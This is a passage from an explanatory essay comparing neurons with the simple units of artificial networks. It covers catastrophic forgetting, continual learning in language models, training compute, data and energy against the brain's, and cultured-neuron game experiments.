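But "necessary" is too strong, because a brain could hold the prediction and the actual signal in two neighbouring neurons instead of two parts of one. Several of the reviewed models already use separate neurons for errors. The models also require dendrites to behave differently from the soma in living animals, but in the CA1 recordings in particular, the two were usually active together. However, most of those recordings involved little new learning, which is when the difference should matter most.

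If the argument is right, dendrites could be important for learning but contribute little to the resulting abilities. A computer can run backpropagation directly because its program can access every weight and store each layer's activity until the error is known.

Dendrites might also protect old memories by keeping new ones on separate branches. In 2015, Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan reported that learning different movements caused calcium spikes on different branches of the same neurons in mice. When they switched off a type of inhibitory cell, the spikes for both movements often occurred on the same branches, and learning one movement disrupted the synaptic changes from the other. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* describes a model in which storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dendrites, without more complex synapses. Capacity grows because, as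 with sparse activity, each new memory disturbs fewer of the synapses that hold old ones.

### How artificial networks forget and stop learning

Precise weights do not prevent artificial networks from forgetting. Fusi gives the example of a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. If it sees all ten digits in random order, it can reach nearly 100% accuracy. If it learns them in pairs, starting with 0 and 1, and never sees the earlier pairs again, it ends up recognising 8 and 9 but does little better than chance on the rest. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training on 8 and 9 does not penalise changes that ruin the network's ability to recognise 0 and 1.

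One remedy gives every weight extra variables, somewhat like the hidden variables of a synapse. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is a weight's current value, wᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Learning a new task therefore mainly changes the weights that matter little to the old one. In 2018, Christos Kaplanis and colleagues used the beaker model's synapses in programs that learn by trial and error, and the programs forgot less when their tasks alternated.

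*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, describes this approach as promising, but it doesn't work for every kind of task. In 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias tested it on the digits learned in pairs. When they told the network which pair a digit came from, protecting the important weights gave about 99% accuracy. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, accuracy fell to about 20%, no better than without protection. The network had never trained on 0s and 8s together, for example, so keeping its old weights could not help it learn to tell them apart. Replaying imitations of earlier digits during training gave about 90%.

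Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained deep networks on long series of tasks, such as telling apart two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. This method keeps a running record of each unit's usefulness, which adds a variable to the unit without changing what the unit computes.

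Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, to see how quickly it learned.

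At first, larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse. The smallest began to decline after the first round, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The number of language sessions before the decline was roughly

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, although that is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

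The effect was small, a few per cent or less in most models. But it also appeared in three models that learned all the languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. Some units had become almost inactive, including more than 95% of those in one layer, but neither this nor any other change the researchers measured fully explained the decline. Brains may avoid the problem partly because neurons adjust their own activity, as the cortical neurons did when Turrigiano and colleagues silenced them.

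### How language models keep learning without complex weights

Companies usually avoid these problems by training a language model on a huge mixture of text and then keeping its weights fixed while people use it. When they train it further, they can mix old examples with the new ones. This is a form of replay, with the advantage over the brain's version that a computer can store the original examples exactly. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how models are now updated throughout their lives, either in their weights or in the software around them, such as a store of notes and skills.

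External memory lets a model improve without changing its weights. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an AI system that repairs computer programs keeps notes on what worked and consults them later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that a system based on Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with a growing memory of feedback as with a fixed collection of documents. The notes were also useful to other models.

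Notes don't fade, but they can still interfere with one another. A rule that the program-repairing system learned from one type of error can appear in its instructions for an unrelated type. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists similar problems, such as retrieving irrelevant notes and applying old lessons to changed tasks. The difficulty is therefore finding the right note rather than preserving it.

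*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares changing a model's weights with changing its instructions. The researchers taught Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, to use software tools, then to answer financial questions and then biology questions. A method that rewrites the instructions improved the model's financial performance by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. So a model whose weights never change can still forget badly if new instructions replace the old ones.

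Only one method left all three skills at or above their starting level. It changed the weights but kept the previous version of the model as a teacher, so the new version had to learn the new examples while giving answers similar to the old version's. The old copy changes only between stages, so it adds a slower-changing record to the fast-changing weights, much as the later beakers do for the first one in Benna and Fusi's synapse. But the copy is needed only during training.

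Such stability was a drawback in a different test, in which the researchers updated the model with facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Methods that train a model to stay close to its earlier version were slow to replace outdated facts. A form of trial-and-error learning worked best but was sensitive to unreliable feedback. No method did best at everything, though these results come from one fairly small model.

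Replay, retraining and external memory can therefore do much of what complex synapses seem to do, if a system can store old examples, notes or copies of itself elsewhere. A device that had to learn constantly from its surroundings, with coarse weights and no room for old data, would face much the same problem as a brain. Amit's chip was such a device. Complex artificial synapses could also be useful in future chips that store each weight in a physical part with only a few reliable levels.

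## What present AI systems show about simple units

Current AI systems are networks of simple units, and they can solve hard problems in mathematics and write large programs. If thinking required complex neurons, they could do neither. This evidence covers only the abilities these systems have, and they may need far more data and energy than a brain to acquire them.

### A trillion weights and 100 trillion synapses

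In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods used to train neural networks, told CBS News that a chatbot knew far more than a person, even though the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. He thought this suggested that chatbots had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". A few months earlier, according to Fortune (2023), he had said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one human.

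Many leading companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but some publish them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. So Hinton's figure of a trillion is still reasonable for a capable model.

The ratio of 100 to one makes brains look worse than they are, because most synapses serve other functions, such as vision and movement. If Byrnes is right that general knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, around 16 trillion synapses store it. A weight can also hold more information than a synapse. At 16 bits per weight and 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain has only about five times as much storage for this kind of knowledge as the model. The model still stores far more facts than a person does, although nobody has measured how many more.

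Besides Hinton's explanation, a better learning method, another is that the brain has so many connections and so little experience that it doesn't need to pack its knowledge tightly. Hinton pointed out in 2014 that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses but live for only about 10⁹ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Kimi K2, by contrast, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 for every weight.

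Language models also need many repetitions to store facts densely in their weights, whereas people often remember a fact after hearing it once or twice. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

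### How much computing learning takes

Carlsmith's figure for a brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives a rough total for a lifetime of learning. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years, it comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a disclosure by OpenAI with rare details of how Anthropic trains its own models (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

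The table compares 10²⁶ FLOPs with a 30-year life under different assumptions about what it takes to replace a neuron.

| Basis of the estimate | Whole brain, FLOP/s | 30 years, FLOPs | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 times less |
| A branched ELM model for each neuron | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 16 times more |
| A deep network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 20,000 times more |

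"Most" may leave out the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks Claude Fable and Claude Mythos probably used more compute, and bases one calculation on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for Fable 5. The total in the last row would still be nearly 7,000 times higher than that.

A system can therefore learn to converse, program and do advanced mathematics with a tiny fraction of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. If neurons do that much computing, most of it is unnecessary for these abilities, at least for a system that learns the way Claude does. But the comparison cannot show how much computing neurons do, because a brain also runs a body and makes sense of what it sees and hears, and may use some of its computing for tasks that no language model attempts.

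Language models also have a great advantage because they learn from text that people wrote. A mathematician may have taken years to find a proof that the model gets from a textbook without repeating the search. The total for a human life also leaves out earlier work, namely the evolution that shaped the newborn brain.

If the first row's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, a model that used 10²⁶ FLOPs did 100 times as much computing as a person's brain does in 30 years. People who think neurons are simple then have to explain why brains need so much less computing to learn, perhaps because they have better learning rules or a better starting point. People who think each neuron is a powerful computer have to explain how AI does so much with less computing than they believe the brain uses.

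### What networks of simple units can do

Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, followed in November, also produced with AI. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

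These results rule out the strongest version of the claim that thinking needs complex neurons. A machine without dendrites can find a proof that mathematicians have missed, which is thinking by any ordinary standard.

AI is much less dependable at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

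The remaining failures are not good evidence against simple units. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Scores improved over the following year, but nobody replaced the units with anything like a neuron, so the improvement must have come from other changes. The failures seen in 2026 may also disappear without any change to the units, although there could still be a limit that better training cannot overcome.

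Kaplan's figures show how much training can matter on its own. A model first learns to predict text, then learns through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The OpenAI comparison is rough because the test settings varied.

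The units in these systems are slightly richer than the one McCulloch and Pitts described. Many language models use gated units, which multiply two sums together:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ) × Σ vᵢxᵢ

Here the vᵢ are a second set of weights on the same inputs. If the first factor is zero, the unit outputs zero whatever the second sum is, so one combination of inputs can switch another off. In 2020 Noam Shazeer found that gated units made language models slightly better at predicting text, even with the same total number of weights. Language models also use attention, which calculates for each token how much every earlier token should count towards it.

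Some dendrites seem to multiply signals, as gated units do, so gated units offer modest support for the idea that richer units help. But a gated unit with 1,000 inputs needs only about 2,000 multiplications, while the deep network that imitated a cortical neuron needed around 20 million FLOPs for every millisecond of activity.

### How much data learning takes

Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or perhaps 12 trillion words. That is more than 100,000 times the roughly 100 million words a 13-year-old has probably heard or read. A person who read 250 words a minute nonstop for 80 years would read only about 10 billion words.

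Counting words leaves out everything a child sees. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain around 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as a large language model's training text. But what a person sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so much of this data is repetitive. Children who are born blind also learn to speak, so vision cannot fully explain how people learn language from so few words.

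Patel and colleagues describe evolution as "pre-training" that equips animals to detect threats and pick out basic features of what they see. The genome is too small to store anything like the knowledge in a language model, but it could encode good rules for learning or a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices.

Simple units may also need less data than current practice suggests. Companies have had plenty of text but limited computing, so they have had little reason to use text efficiently. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how well a language model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They used larger networks, repeated the text, penalised large weights much more heavily and combined several models. They estimated that this approach, with 200 million tokens, could match a standard one with about five times as much text. A fivefold saving is far short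 of a factor of 100,000, but it required no change to the units and came partly from having more weights for each piece of data, as brains do.

### Cultured neurons against learning programs

Researchers at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, have tried to compare neurons and programs directly by having both play a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. For the neurons, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, used cultures of about a million human or mouse cells on a chip covered with electrodes.

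Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode indicated the position in one direction, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated it in the other. Activity in certain parts of the culture moved the paddle. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief, predictable stimulus. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation and then a four-second pause. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity in response to this feedback.

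A 20-minute session contained about 69 rallies on average, so the researchers gave three standard reinforcement-learning programs 70 rallies each. The cultures averaged longer rallies than all three programs, and only the cultures' rallies were significantly longer in the rest of the session than in the first five minutes. After training for tens of thousands of rallies, all three programs overtook the cultures.

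The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. These programs normally learn from far more than seventy rallies. The researchers tried various settings, but they did not compare the cultures with the programs that learn fastest from little data. The experiment also measures how quickly a system finds a very simple rule, "move the paddle towards the ball", which a programmer could write in a line or two.

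In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), the company and Honda's European research institute tested 26 cultures on a different task, steering through a six-by-six grid towards food. Signals indicated whether the "smell" was strongest ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind, and the cells could move forward or turn left or right. The researchers screened 1,296 ways of delivering the signals over more than 4,000 hours, retested the best 64 and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With these settings, the cultures scored about 1.2 times as much as a deep Q-network, a standard learning program, after the same number of steps.

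The equal number of steps does not include the thousands of hours spent searching for settings. Selecting 12 of the 1,296 settings also favours those that did well by chance, although the researchers reduced this problem by running each shortlisted setting four times. The program had optimised settings too, but a deep network is an odd choice for such a small task. With three possible signals and three actions, a program could store its estimates in a table of nine numbers and would probably learn much faster that way.

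Before the comparisons with learning programs, scientists had objected to how the company described its earlier work. The title of its first Pong paper, in 2022, said that the neurons "learn and exhibit sentience". Thirty researchers criticised the paper in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the work interesting and important but called the cells' behaviour simple circuit responses. These criticisms mainly concern what counts as intelligence.

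Cortical Labs now sells a computer containing living neurons and advertises that its systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks", but the tasks in the Pong and grid experiments were not complex. *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* (Hashemi, March 2026) reported that cultured human cells could also play the shooting game *Doom*, though not very well.

Even if the cultures clearly beat the programs, that would not show that complex neurons were the reason. A culture also differs from a program in having about a million cells that are active before the game begins and that change their synapses by different rules. Blocking the cells' NMDA receptors to test whether dendritic processing matters would give a result that is hard to interpret, because synapses also need those receptors for much of their learning.

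### Energy for learning and for each task

At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 10⁹ seconds. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 language model took 30.84 million hours of work by chips rated at 700 watts. At full power, that is

30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours

This would run about 3,900 brains for 30 years, even without counting the cooling and the rest of the data centre.

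But the company has to train the model only once and can then copy it, whereas 3,900 people would each have to learn everything for themselves. According to Analytics India Magazine, Hinton gives this ability to copy and share knowledge as one reason for AI's efficiency. In a 2024 lecture, he accepted that biological computation needs very little energy but concluded that "digital computation is just better".

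The gap is much smaller for a single short task. In 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so a person who took several minutes to write the same answer would use more. But the brain would have been running anyway. Demanding mental work raises its energy use by only about 5%, or one watt, so the extra energy takes 14 minutes to reach 864 joules. An AI agent that works on a program for hours uses far more energy than a single request.

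Some of the brain's advantage probably comes from how it arranges its hardware. *All On-Board* (2026) tested this on Loihi 2, a brain-inspired chip that keeps memory close to the circuits that use it. The chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart using less than a thousandth of the energy an ordinary processor needed, but it succeeded only 36% of the time, compared with 62% for the processor. The paper suggests that less precise arithmetic and poorer random numbers caused the lower success rate. The chip used an ordinary learning method that stores its estimates in a table, so the energy saving did not depend on making the units more like neurons. The saving would probably be smaller compared with the specialised chips used for large AI models.

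### Simple units may be enough, or they may cost more

These results may mean that simple units are sufficient, and that what a network can do depends on its arrangement, data and training. The evidence for this is strong where AI already performs well. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and the Sonnet models improved with almost no change in how well they predicted text, both without neuron-like units.

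Another interpretation is that AI makes up for simple units with more data, energy and retraining. AI models do use more data and energy in training than a brain uses to learn. Companies also keep most models' weights fixed during use, partly because further training can damage what a model has learned. Some models fail completely if they lose one important weight. The internal machinery of neurons might help the brain avoid these problems.

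It is unclear whether simple units cause present AI systems' heavy use of data and energy or their vulnerability to damage. If they did, changing only the units should let a network learn from much less data or withstand more damage. Artificial dendrites have so far brought mixed gains, mostly on small image tasks, and much of the benefit seems to come from sparse connections. Changes to training have reduced the need for data, and changes to hardware have reduced energy use. For now, AI's successes show that simple units can produce a great deal of intelligence, but its demands for data and energy have too many possible causes to show that richer units would reduce them.

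### Why success with simple units does not make neurons wasteful

AI systems and brains have reached some of the same abilities under very different conditions. A data centre can draw many megawatts, and its staff can replace a faulty chip within hours. An animal has to learn from its own experience, on a few watts, with signals that travel a million times more slowly than a chip's. A feature that halves the number of examples needed for learning could save an animal's life but hardly be worth adding to an AI system trained on trillions of words.

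Language models also depend on brains for most of what they learn. Nobody has trained a network to do modern mathematics without using mathematics that people wrote. AI can learn without human examples in a few areas. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess and Go in 2017 by playing only against itself, but it had the exact rules and could play millions of games. Animals rarely get such clear feedback or so many attempts.

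Nobody has built a machine from simple units that, like the brain, runs on about 20 watts, learns from roughly what one child sees and hears, and keeps working for decades as its parts wear out. Engineers would have to build one to show that the brain's complexity is wasteful.
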